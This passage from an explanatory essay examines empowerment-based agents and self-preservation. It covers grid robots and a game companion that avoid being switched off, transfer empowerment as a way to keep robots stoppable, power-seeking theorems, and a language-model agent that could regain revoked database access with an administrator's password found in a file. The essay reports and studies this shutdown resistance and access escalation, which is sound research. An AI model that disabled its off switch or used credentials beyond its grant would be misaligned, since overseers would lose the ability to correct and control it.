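Kiefer also compares both principles with active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to reduce its uncertainty and to make its observations match built-in preferences, which can include staying alive. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, tested all three kinds of agent in a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. The food came and went, and an agent had to visit a corner to find out whether it had any. Each step used one unit of energy, a meal restored 15, and the agent could store up to 30.

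The maximum occupancy agent travelled between the corners 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for an active inference agent with a similar lifespan. In its most predictable setting, the active inference agent lived much longer, averaging 4,883 steps, but spent 99.8 per cent of its time on one food source. The empowerment agent also found food and stayed near it. Its five-step horizon was too short to reach the other corner, which was eight steps away. A horizon of ten would have required checking about 9.8 million action sequences for each state instead of 3,125, which the researchers judged to be too much computation.

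The experiment is weak evidence about which principle produces the richest behaviour, because Moreno-Bote also helped develop the maximum occupancy principle and the short horizon put empowerment at a disadvantage. An appendix contains a more useful result about survival. Active inference agents minimise a running cost, and the modeller has to assign a cost to being dead. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set it to zero, agents in most of the more random settings rated being nearly dead above being fully fed, because each further step alive added to the running cost and being dead added nothing.

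The agent's existing preferences implied a penalty for death of about 1,382. With that value the agent lived far longer but kept to a much smaller part of the grid. The main experiments used 100 instead, because the agent then both survived and explored, so in this version of active inference the modeller chooses how strong the drive to survive is.

### Does empowerment supply the motive to survive?

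Empowerment needs no such number, because death already has the lowest possible value. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that this can be enough to make an agent feed itself. They put agents with five-step empowerment in the four-room arena and gave them no goal of staying alive. The agents preferred the middle of a room, where they could reach the most states, but went to the food when their energy was low, so they alternated between the two places. This is the best evidence that empowerment can give an agent a motive to survive. Empowerment also spares the designer from listing the variables that matter and setting safe limits for each.

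The opposing view is that empowerment is a means of survival for agents that already want to survive. Christov-Moore and colleagues start with an agent that strives to persist and derive empowerment from that, because control over its surroundings helps it persist. Kiefer's comparison also supports this view. He cites a result that empowerment is a special case of active inference in which the agent ignores risk, defined as the mismatch between the outcomes it expects and those it prefers. Removing risk therefore also removes any built-in preference for staying alive.

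The main argument for this view is that an agent following the greedy rule will risk death for more options. Suppose a robot can move to a safe place with 2.6 bits of empowerment or try to reach a place with 3 bits, with a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed on the way. The expected empowerment of the risky move is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 bits, so the robot takes it. If it took the same risk ten times, it would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving. A robot with a homeostatic drive to minimise the likelihood of its destruction would choose the safe place every time.

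A defender of empowerment can reply that the problem is looking only one move ahead. If the robot adds up its expected empowerment over two steps, and the second step is safe either way, the gamble gives 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.6 = 5.04 bits and the safe choice gives 5.2, so the robot declines the gamble. But it would still accept the risk for a large enough gain in empowerment, because it values survival only for the future options that survival provides.

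A storm would separate the two motives more clearly. Suppose a robot can enter a shelter, where it will be unable to do anything for 100 steps and will then wake up undamaged. If it stays outside, the storm will destroy it at the next step. With a horizon of five steps, its empowerment is zero either way, so the greedy rule gives it no reason to enter the shelter. This is true even if the robot predicts perfectly that it will wake up, because outcomes beyond its horizon don't count. If the storm were still a few steps off, a robot with a two-step horizon would prefer to stay outside, where its empowerment would be 3.70 bits for the moment.

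A robot with a homeostatic drive would enter the shelter. So would the maximum occupancy agent described above, because 161 nats of future value, discounted over 100 steps, are still worth 59 nats to it. An empowerment-maximising robot would enter if its horizon were well over 100 steps, or if it added up its empowerment over a long enough future. The food-seeking result is therefore real but limited. Empowerment gives an agent a motive to avoid becoming powerless within its horizon, and this motive protects its life only when avoiding powerlessness in that period also keeps it alive.

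A survival drive defined by target values for battery charge and bodily condition can also be fully satisfied when empowerment is zero. This would happen in a sealed charging bay that kept a robot's battery full and its body in perfect condition forever but never let it act. Under Christov-Moore and colleagues' definition, the bay is a terminal state because the robot can reach no other state from it, so a robot with their homeostatic drive would avoid it, as would one that maximizes empowerment. Their idea of survival thus includes some ability to act. A designer who combines the two drives still has to decide how much risk of destruction to accept for an extra bit of empowerment.

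## Robots and game characters that avoid being switched off

A person with an off switch can take away all of a robot's options. Salge and Polani studied this case in their 2017 proposal to replace the Three Laws of Robotics. Isaac Asimov's science-fiction laws tell a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani wanted measures that a robot could compute without understanding words such as "harm", and they proposed the robot's own empowerment as a counterpart to the third law. They also thought the usual safety measure, a switch that stops everything, was too crude, because a robot may be doing something vital when it stops.

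### A robot that stops when a person comes close

In one simulation, a robot and a person share a flat area with obstacles. When the person comes within a fixed distance, a safety mechanism disables the robot until the person moves away. The robot treats the person as part of its surroundings. The simulation predicts where the person will go using 2,000 random paths covering the next three steps.

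Salge and Polani calculated and mapped the robot's empowerment at each position. Empowerment begins to fall just outside the shutdown distance, where the person might step closer, and is zero inside it. The map implies that a robot following the greedy rule would keep away from the person, even though the shutdown might last only moments, but it does not record a robot actually moving away.

They then changed only the prediction of the person's movement, from one in which the person might go in any direction to a more accurate one in which the person tends towards the upper left. The area of low empowerment shifted with the predicted movement, and its edge became sharper. To see why the edge sharpens, suppose a robot has 2.32 bits of empowerment while it can act, and its model gives a 50 per cent chance that the person will disable it before the final reading. Its empowerment is then 1.16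 bits. If it knew which way the person would go, the same position would give it either 2.32 bits or none. A robot that predicts people well can therefore stay close to someone who is walking away from it, and needs to avoid only the places where that person is going.

An earlier experiment used a physical robot programmed to follow a person. A map of its own empowerment kept the robot away from walls and out of a narrow passage. The robot's model did not include the person's behaviour, so the experiment did not test whether the robot would avoid someone who could stop it.

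Predictability matters for an ordinary off switch too. Suppose the grid robot with five moves and a two-step horizon has a position sensor that goes blank when someone switches the robot off for good. Without the switch, the robot has 3.70 bits of empowerment. If a person presses the switch at random, with a 10 per cent chance at each step, empowerment falls to 0.81 × 3.70 = 3.00 bits. If the person instead presses it whenever, and only when, the robot moves north, the robot can still reach nine cells or produce the blank reading, and these ten outcomes give 3.32 bits. The robot therefore has less to gain from disabling a switch whose use follows a known rule, because it can choose whether to trigger it.

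A person who can repair the robot may still attract it. Salge and Polani expect a robot that values only its own empowerment to drift away over time from people who offer no such benefit.

### A game companion in the line of fire

In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, described a computer-controlled companion for a simple dungeon game. The companion helps a player who must cross rooms and fight enemies. It has no list of goals, and chooses the action with the highest expected score:

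score = 0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.2 × companion's own empowerment + 0.3 × companion's influence on what the player senses

The horizon is two actions. The designers found the three weights by trial and error, and gave the player's empowerment the largest weight because they wanted the companion to prioritize the player.

At first, the companion sometimes moved out of the player's line of fire. Each character could move in four directions, shoot or idle, and the companion treated all six of the player's actions as equally likely. It therefore assumed a one-in-six chance that the player would shoot, which is far too high for an ally.

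The designers corrected this with an assumption they call trust. When predicting the player's actions, the companion ignored any that would probably reduce its empowerment from a positive value to zero. Positions in the line of fire then scored higher, so the companion was more likely to stay in them. The designers consider some assumption of this kind strictly necessary for supportive behaviour.

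The trust assumption changed what the companion expected, but not what it valued. A robot that made the same assumption about its operator would stay where the operator could reach its off switch because it expected nobody to press it, so its cooperation would be fragile. Guckelsberger and colleagues also recommend that the companion learn how the player really behaves. If that learned model replaced the trust assumption, a robot whose operator switched it off every evening would soon have a reason to avoid the operator again.

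In another scene, one enemy threatened the companion while a second threatened the player. When the player would only be injured, the companion first escaped its own death, then killed the player's attacker, and finally dealt with its own attacker. Salge and Polani point out that this breaks the order of Asimov's laws but may still suit the player, who loses a little health and keeps a companion. When the player had just one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player. Its choice therefore depended on how much the player stood to lose and on the weights.

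The designers also had to change the game before the companion would respond to injuries. In many games, a character with one health point left can act as well as a healthy one. An injury that is not about to kill the character therefore leaves its two-step empowerment unchanged, so the companion had no reason to prevent it. The designers made actions fail more often as health fell, so that a character with half its health had half the usual chance of success. An empowerment-maximising agent may likewise ignore slow damage to its own body until it limits the agent's actions within the horizon.

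All of this evidence comes from a few scenes that the designers built and judged by watching the companion. They left tests with human players for later work.

### The argument that a robot would resist shutdown

Guckelsberger and Salge made the general argument in the same year. It has four steps:

1. An agent that needs energy and materials must be able to act on the world and perceive the results. Zero empowerment means that it has lost this ability.
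2. An agent in this condition cannot recover without outside help. Zero empowerment therefore marks death, in the sense of being unable to recover unaided.
3. Switching a robot off always brings its empowerment to zero, because nothing the robot does can give it back control. This is true even if its battery is full.
4. A robot that maintains its empowerment would therefore "try to hinder an external force from shutting it down".

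They distinguish this kind of death from a final one, which happens if nobody turns the robot back on and it eventually decays until no outside help can restore it.

The comparison with the battery is the strongest part of the argument. Switching a robot off reduces its empowerment but not its charge, so a robot that monitored only its charge would register no loss. A designer who uses empowerment does not have to list shutdown as something bad. However, each step of the argument has exceptions, and they affect the conclusion in different ways.

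An agent with zero empowerment may still be working. A completely paralysed robot can still process what it sees, and a completely blinded one can still move, but both score zero. Guckelsberger and Salge accept part of this, since they count an agent that cannot regain control alone as dead in their sense, even if its internal organisation is intact. But the score does not indicate whether an agent can regain control. A robot blinded by bright sunlight, for example, may see again when a cloud passes.

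Slow feedback can produce the same score in a robot whose motors and sensor both work. *Trust as Extended Control* (2021), a paper on cooperation between people and robots, notes that a robot's empowerment falls as the delay in its feedback grows. If the grid robot has a five-step horizon and its position readings arrive two steps late, the final reading reflects only its first three moves, and its empowerment falls from 5.93 to 4.64 bits. With a five-step delay, its empowerment is zero.

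**An agent with zero empowerment may recover unaided.** As with the robot halfway through a repair, this step holds only if the horizon is long enough to include any recovery already under way. If someone switches the grid robot off and a timer restarts it ten steps later, its five-step empowerment is zero until the restart is less than five steps away. Its 15-step empowerment is 5.93 bits immediately after the shutdown, because it will have five free moves after it restarts and can reach 61 cells.

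**Switching a robot off does not always bring its empowerment to zero.** The timer is an exception here too, because it turns the robot back on, and the same is true if the robot expects a person to do so. If there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will turn it on after ten steps, and otherwise it stays off, its 15-step empowerment is half of 5.93 bits, or 2.97 bits. The formula treats a reliable person and a reliable timer in the same way. Guckelsberger and Salge's definition of death distinguishes between them, because it depends on whether the robot can recover without help.

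**A robot that only has to keep its empowerment above zero may have no reason to hinder a shutdown.** With a 15-step horizon, for example, it has no reason to resist a ten-step shutdown if a timer then restarts it. A robot that maximises its empowerment still prefers to stay on, because 15 free moves let it reach 481 cells, which gives it 8.91 bits of empowerment. The automatic restart reduces its loss but doesn't remove it. With a horizon of 100 steps, the loss shrinks to 0.30 bits, which a modest reward for cooperating could outweigh.

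The offer of a repair can reverse a robot's preference for staying on. Suppose the robot has lost its north-south drive, and a technician makes a single offer to switch it off for ten steps and repair it. With a horizon of 13 steps, the robot can reach 27 cells if it refuses and 25 if it accepts, so it refuses. With a horizon of 14, the numbers are 29 and 41, so it accepts. If the offer stayed open, the robot could postpone the repair, as in the earlier calculation for self-repair, and would need a horizon of 16. A robot that maximises empowerment could therefore go to the technician by itself and cooperate with the shutdown.

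When the shutdown is permanent, a longer horizon instead increases the robot's gain from disabling the switch. If a person has a 10 per cent chance of pressing the switch at each step, disabling it would add 0.23 bits to the robot's one-step empowerment and 2.43 bits to its five-step empowerment. The five-step gain is larger because the person has more chances to press the switch before the final reading.

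The robot must also be able to foresee the shutdown and prevent it. A robot with a five-step horizon has no reason to protect itself against a switch that someone will press ten steps from now. If a permanent shutdown is unavoidable within the horizon, all the robot's actions score zero, and the greedy rule gives it no reason to resist. The argument holds for a robot that can prevent a shutdown within its horizon and expects the shutdown to leave it with fewer options than staying on would.

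### Transfer empowerment and a reason to stay stoppable

As a possible remedy, Salge and Polani also propose in their 2017 article that a robot should value transfer empowerment from the human to itself. Transfer empowerment is the channel capacity from one agent's actions to another agent's sensors, so here it measures how much the person's actions could change what the robot later senses.

In the simulation with the shutdown distance, this quantity is slightly higher in a ring around the person. At that distance, a small movement by the person determines whether the robot stops, which affects its later position. Farther away, the person cannot affect the robot within the horizon. A robot that maximized only this quantity would stay near the ring, where the person could stop it.

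Suppose the robot is about to move east, and a person can either press its off switch or leave it alone. The robot's next reading will be blank if the person presses the switch and will show the cell to the east otherwise, so the person has 1 bit of transfer empowerment. If the person can't reach the switch and has no other influence on the robot, the value is zero. Disabling the switch would therefore remove 1 bit of transfer empowerment, which the robot values.

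The companion in the dungeon valued its own influence on the player's sensors, which kept it close enough to help. For a robot, Salge and Polani prefer to value the person's influence on the robot's sensors, because control over the robot's position is limited, and where the person has more of it, the robot has less. In their maps, this transfer empowerment is higher in the same area around the person where the robot's own empowerment begins to fall. Rewarding the robot for its influence over the person could encourage it to take control away from the person.

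But transfer empowerment rewards any influence the person has on the robot, not just the ability to stop it. In another of Salge and Polani's simulations, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them. Transfer empowerment is then highest when the robot keeps its distance, outside the shutdown zone but within sight of the person. They regard this as an advantage, since people could learn to direct such a robot with gestures. They also note that transfer empowerment does not depend on which response the robot gives to each action, as long as the responses are consistent.

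A robot could be highly responsive to people and still have little reason to let them turn it off. Suppose it reliably copies a person who can move in four directions or stand still. Those five actions already give 2.32 bits of transfer empowerment. A working off switch adds a sixth outcome and raises this to 2.58 bits, so the robot would lose only 0.26 bits by disabling the switch, instead of 1 bit.

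### What sets the balance

Suppose a robot's score is its own empowerment plus a weight w times the person's transfer empowerment, and the person can influence the robot only through an off switch. If the person has a 10 per cent chance of pressing the switch at each step, the robot will leave the switch working when w is greater than 0.23 with a one-step horizon, or 2.43 with a five-step horizon. If the person is certain to press it at the next step, w must exceed 2.32 with a one-step horizon, or 5.93 with a five-step horizon.

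The required weight is highest when the person intends to switch the robot off. Transfer empowerment measures what the person could do, so it stays at 1 bit however likely they are to press the switch, while the robot's own empowerment depends on what it predicts they will do. A weight that keeps the robot stoppable in everyday use may therefore fail in an emergency. All these weights would have to be nearly four times as high for the robot that also copies gestures.

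The definition of empowerment does not determine the weights. Salge and Polani discuss a weighted sum and ask whether the weights can be chosen non-arbitrarily, but do not settle on a method. They also consider a strict ranking in which the robot first maximises the person's own empowerment, the channel from the person's actions to the person's sensors. They object that the robot could almost always raise this first quantity a little more, so the others would never count. Guckelsberger and colleagues set their weights by hand, and suggest either using such a ranking instead or evolving better weights through automated play. The designer also decides whether the agent tries to raise or lower each quantity. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) used the companion's principle to create opponents that try to reduce the player's empowerment.

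*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) examines corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system or shut it down. It proves that no single reward added up over time can meet five standard conditions for corrigibility in every environment of a broad class. The paper instead keeps several rewards separate and ranks them, with the safety rewards setting hard limits on what the agent may do before its task counts.

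A limit of this kind, such as at least 1 bit of transfer empowerment, would avoid Salge and Polani's objection, because once the robot has met it, the lower-ranked terms can determine what the robot does. But the robot that copies gestures would meet this requirement even with its switch disabled, so the designer would have to include the switch in the rule. That would mean specifying a safety feature by hand, which a general measure such as empowerment was meant to make unnecessary.

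Salge and Polani suggest that the balance might arise on its own. People build robots to increase their own options, so a robot that maximised a person's empowerment over a long enough horizon might preserve itself and respond to people only as far as this helped them. They also point out that if the person and the robot could both sense everything, transfer empowerment from the person to the robot would equal the person's own empowerment. In that case, the person's options would already include stopping the robot.

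Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, analysed a related proposal mathematically. Their robot tries to preserve and increase human power over the long term, and places no value on its own options. They measure this power by how reliably people could attain many different goals. A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power.

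In one of their models, a person has a pause button and a destroy button, and the robot can enable or disable each. A working button gives the person more outcomes to choose from, but pressing it takes away the robot's help, either temporarily or permanently. For most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. It may disable the pause button too if it estimates that the person is very likely to press one of the buttons, or if the person depends heavily on its help.

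This result supports the first half of Salge and Polani's suggestion, since the robot protects itself only for the person's sake. But it also shows that removing the robot's own empowerment from the score would not guarantee that people could switch it off. Heitzig and Potham propose a change that might help, which is to make the robot assume that it could at some point start acting at random. The robot would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it, and in their model lower dependence makes it more willing to leave the pause button working. Their result is a proof about a very small imaginary world, and they leave experiments to later work.

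### Tests since 2017

Van der Heiden, van Hoof, Salge and colleagues (2022) ran the closest test of transfer empowerment in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*. They trained pairs of simulated agents in which a speaker knew the location of a target and a listener had to move there. Besides the task reward, the agents earned a bonus for transfer empowerment, measured here from one agent's action to the other's next action. The bonus therefore rewarded an agent for responding reliably to its partner, not just for being physically affected by it.

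The results depended on the task. When the speaker could name a landmark, agents trained with the bonus finished farther from the target, at an average of 0.414 units compared with 0.221 for agents trained without it. In a harder task with more landmarks than signals, the two groups did about equally well. In the hardest task, which added obstacles and hid the landmarks from the listener, agents with the bonus finished closer to the target, at 0.440 units compared with 0.520, and hit obstacles less than half as often. The learning curves are averages of only three training runs.

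In the hardest task, only listeners trained with the bonus used the waiting action, and one of the speaker's signals reliably made such a listener wait. Van der Heiden and colleagues speculate that the bonus helped to keep this rarely useful action available until it could become a response to a "stop" signal. The result is relevant to stopping a robot, but the listener lost only time on the task by waiting. It did not value its own empowerment, and the speaker could not switch it off.

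Other studies concentrate on the person's empowerment. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and others used it in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) to keep a robot from getting in the way of people nearby. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase a person's influence on future states. These states describe both the person and the robot, so the person's influence on the robot is included. Neither objective weighs the person's empowerment against the robot's own.

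The central question about Salge and Polani's remedy therefore still seems untested. An experiment would need a robot that values both its own empowerment and transfer empowerment, and that can disable its off switch. Experimenters could then vary the weight, the horizon and how often a person presses the switch, and see when the robot leaves the switch alone.

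## What this implies for self-preservation in AI systems

An AI system could protect itself for two reasons. If its objective is its own empowerment, staying operational is part of that objective, because a permanent shutdown reduces its empowerment to zero. This is direct self-preservation, the kind considered so far. A system with some other objective may also protect itself, because it can achieve little once it is switched off or broken. Most of the debate about self-preservation in AI systems concerns this second kind, called instrumental self-preservation.

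Today's language models are not known to be trained to maximise their own empowerment. Some have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, but those results are relevant to direct self-preservation only by analogy.

### Survival as a means to other goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short conference talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so by its own standard it should avoid being turned off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the reasoning to damage. Neither argument requires the robot to value its existence or its body for their own sake.

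Whether such a robot would look after its sensors depends on how its designer writes the goal. Omohundro imagines a register inside the robot that counts its wins. If the goal is to maximize the number in the register, the robot can raise it without playing and has no more need of an accurate camera than the agent with the command echo. But the robot needs to see the board if its goal is to win actual games, because changing the register doesn't help it do that.

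Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes both points more precise. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, and measures its power by the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that it can bring about. A destroyed agent has only one distribution left. A surviving agent can usually bring about the same one by doing nothing, and can also bring about others, so an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer survival. Free information also never narrows the range, because the agent can ignore it. An agent with goals about the world therefore has a reason to keep its sensors informative, a reason that an empowerment-maximising agent may lack.

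### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a formal version of the claim about shutdown in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They work with finite Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a reward to each state. The agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would earn more reward.

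Their result on shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Any reward function's values can be reassigned among the states in different ways. If the agent could stay in some state other than shutdown for good, at least as many of these reassignments make it optimal to end up outside shutdown as make it optimal to end up there.

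Suppose the agent could remain forever in any of three states, shutdown and two others, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders. With ten alternatives to shutdown, 10 in 11 orders would favour avoiding it. A related theorem covers agents that discount future rewards, but its condition is harder to meet. The options that follow one action must include a copy of the options that follow the other, with only the states renamed.

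The condition that shutdown is terminal excludes many ordinary shutdowns. If a timer or an operator reliably restarts the system, it can still reach other states after shutdown, so the result does not imply that most goals favour avoiding shutdown.

### How power differs from channel capacity

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average value an agent could achieve from there, over many possible goals:

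POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over reward functions R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns under R, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose that each state's reward is an independent, uniform random number between 0 and 1, and that the agent can move in one step to any of k states and stay there. It will choose the state with the highest reward, so its power is the expected maximum of the k rewards, which is k/(k + 1). If a sensor distinguishes all k states, the agent's one-step empowerment is log₂ k.

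| States the agent can choose from | Power | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shutdown) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 2.32 |
| 61 | 0.98 | 5.93 |

Power levels off because an agent with many states to choose from can probably find a good one, but empowerment keeps growing with each doubling of the options. An agent that directly maximised empowerment would therefore keep gaining from new options long after they had stopped mattering much for most goals.

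Power also does not depend on the agent's sensors, because rewards are assigned to states and the theorem assumes that the agent can always identify its state. If the position sensor went blank, every figure in the empowerment column would fall to zero, but the power column would stay the same. Power therefore resembles the rule that scores influence on the world state, which gave a robot a reason to repair its wheels but not its lens. In practice, a blind agent would achieve fewer of its goals, but Turner and colleagues leave agents with incomplete observations to future work.

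Power depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal considered is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. Empowerment needs no list of goals, but it requires a choice of sensor and horizon. Turner and colleagues object to the fixed horizon. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it does not converge as the horizon grows. In another, two states have equal empowerment although one gives the agent more control over what happens before the final step. They acknowledge that defining empowerment over whole paths might deal with these cases.

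Damage has little effect on power if the agent can easily reverse it. With rewards between 0 and 1, two states that can each reach the other in one step with certainty differ in power by at most 1 − γ. If γ is 0.99, losing a tool that the agent can disconnect and reconnect at will reduces its power by at most 0.01. This matches the earlier finding that a damaged robot with a repair kit has almost as much empowerment as a healthy one.

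### Does the theorem apply to trained systems?

Turner and colleagues caution that agents in real tasks often can't observe the full state and that trained policies are rarely optimal. They also show that the action leading to more power can be less likely to be optimal. In one small environment, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second is optimal with probability 2/3 because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

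Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises three further objections. One is that resisting shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that the theorem would have to predict disempowerment to support the larger argument about catastrophic risk. This objection matters for that argument but does not weaken the claim about self-preservation.

In another objection, a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. By the theorem's count, most reward functions now favour entering it. If agents would really do so, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would instead stay out because Dreamland is much like being switched off, counting states does not predict what they do.

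An empowerment-maximising agent might enter Dreamland. If Dreamland had 1,024 states and the agent's sensor could tell them apart, one-step empowerment there would be 10 bits, and the agent would value those bits for their own sake. Thorstad's dilemma is therefore a problem for predictions of instrumental self-preservation, which count states because the agent's goals are unknown.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that the ways an agent's values could be reassigned are little evidence of the values it actually has. He would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. If we list other crimes he might commit, most reassignments of his values would favour some crime, but listing them does not make him more likely to be a criminal. Likewise, training might reliably produce a system that accepts shutdown, however many reward functions would favour resisting it.

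Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. For example, an agent was trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training, and when the coin was moved, the agent ignored it and went to the end. Training similarly doesn't determine the values of states the agent has never visited. If shutdown is one of these states and n of the others are suitable alternatives, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90 per cent for nine alternatives.

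The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that every goal compatible with the training rewards is equally likely, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Thorstad objects to the assumption of equal likelihood. A system that learned to accept shutdown in a thousand situations may well accept it in the next, even though the training rewards do not require it to. The result also depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states, just as empowerment depends on how finely the modeller divides the sensor readings. The proof shows that self-preservation is compatible with the training rewards, but not how often it occurs.

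Developers could train against the tendency directly. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that this is not very hard for developers who try, though he still expects systems that plan strategically towards problematic goals to have incentives to seek power by default. Richard Ngo and colleagues argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that penalising observed power-seeking could inadvertently reward a system for seeking power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely.

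Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, which limits Tarsney's partial defence. He proves that no general notion of power can rank every pair of options for an agent with unknown goals. Survival is among the easier cases because death closes nearly all possibilities. Without knowing an agent's goals, it is much harder to predict whether it would give up one tool to save another.

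### The body of a software agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reads the result. Its actuators are the tools it can call and the messages it can send. Its sensors are whatever supplies text to the model, including tool results, error messages and logs. Permissions and credentials are part of its body state because they determine which calls have any effect. Memory is also part of the body state, and it lets the agent work out what situation it is in, as the AIBO's memory kept track of the book.

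In a chain of several such agents, each one's output becomes the next one's input. *Learning to Choose* (2026) applies empowerment to such a chain and attributes low empowerment to actions that fail to propagate, for example because meaning drifts between agents or an agent carries out a plan incorrectly. For the first agent, such a fault has the same effect as a slipping wheel.

An agent can have information about something without control over it, and *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) constructs extreme cases of this and of the reverse. An agent that observes a hidden quantity perfectly but cannot affect anything has zero empowerment, like a program that can only read a log. An agent that never observes the quantity but can set m unrelated switches has m bits of empowerment. A third agent overwrites the quantity it was supposed to track with a constant, so it knows the new value exactly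 but has learned nothing about the old one. A program that wipes an error log is in much the same position, since it can be sure that the log contains no errors but has not learned what the log contained before.

Reading a log can still increase empowerment if the agent learns from it which actions will work. In an example in *Active Inference* (2026), an agent starts with zero bits of empowerment because all its actions lead to the same observation. Visiting a cue gives it 1 bit of information about the hidden state, and afterwards each action leads to a different state.

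Software agents also have something close to a command echo, because the text that the model reads before each step usually includes a record of its earlier actions. Many agents can also write notes and read them back. A note of 20 characters, each chosen from 64, gives 120 bits of empowerment. If one action can either write such a note or use another tool, losing all the other tools would barely change the total. A modeller who wants empowerment to reflect the loss of a database has to leave the notes and the record out of the sensor reading.

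### Restoring a lost tool

Suppose an agent has eight commands, each with a distinguishable result, and four of them use a company database. Its one-step empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Then its access token, the credential that lets it into the database, expires. The four database commands now return the same error message, which leaves five distinguishable results. The agent has time for one action that is not among the eight:

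| Action | Distinguishable results afterwards | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing about the database | 5 | 2.32 |
| Renew its own token | 8 | 3.00 |
| Use a colleague's token with the same permissions | 8 | 3.00 |
| Log in with an administrator's password left in a file | 32 | 5.00 |

Renewing the token is self-repair, and an agent following the greedy rule would prefer it to doing nothing. Under the same rule, the colleague's token is equally good and the administrator's password is much better. The calculation doesn't define three bits as the agent's normal condition, so the rule gives the agent no reason to stop at restoring the access it had.

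The designer could cap the credit for empowerment at three bits. The administrator's password would then lose its advantage over the renewal, but the two would still tie. The cap would also be too high as soon as the owner decided the agent should have less access.

Suppose the token stopped working because an administrator revoked it, not because it expired. The agent may receive the same error message. Restoring the connection would still count as self-repair, because the agent would recover a lost actuator, but it would also override a decision to restrict the agent. Revoking a tool is in effect a partial shutdown. Legitimate maintenance therefore depends on facts outside the agent's channel: whether the owner still wants the agent to have the tool and has allowed this way of getting it back. An agent that cannot determine these facts would have to ask.

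An agent with a specific task, such as writing a report, has a narrower interest in repair. It has a reason to restore database access only if the report needs the database. Even then, it may not care whether it uses its own token or a borrowed one, unless its goals include respecting permissions. It gains from the administrator's extra commands only if they help with the report, whereas an empowerment-maximising agent gains from all of them.

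### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces EELMA, a method for estimating how much language model agents influence their surroundings. EELMA converts text records of what an agent read and did into numerical representations and trains two scoring functions. One predicts later observations from the present observation alone, and the other from the present observation and the action. The average difference between their scores estimates how many bits the action contributes to the prediction.

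This quantity, "effective empowerment", is the mutual information between an agent's action and a state some random number of steps later, averaged over the states the agent visits. It uses the actions the agent tends to choose, whereas channel capacity uses the most informative distribution of actions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a quantity of this kind "on-policy empowerment". Unlike empowerment proper, it can differ between two agents with identical tools, because one may use them better.

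Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was between 0.80 and 0.94. When the model could not reason in writing before it acted, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, although the available moves were the same. Giving the agent a memory of its previous three steps raised effective empowerment in the puzzle from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

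They then tested four models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Effective empowerment rose with task performance in three of the four areas, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. There was no such relationship on shopping tasks, possibly because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices. In a customer-service test involving airline bookings, models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, the same order as their task performance. In a retail version, where all three failed nearly every task, the order reversed. The smaller models invented many invalid commands, and the varied error messages they got back counted as influence.

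One experiment closely resembles the case of the administrator's password. The researchers removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o with one step of memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts, while the same model without memory never did. Typing valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information cannot be negative, but the estimate can.)

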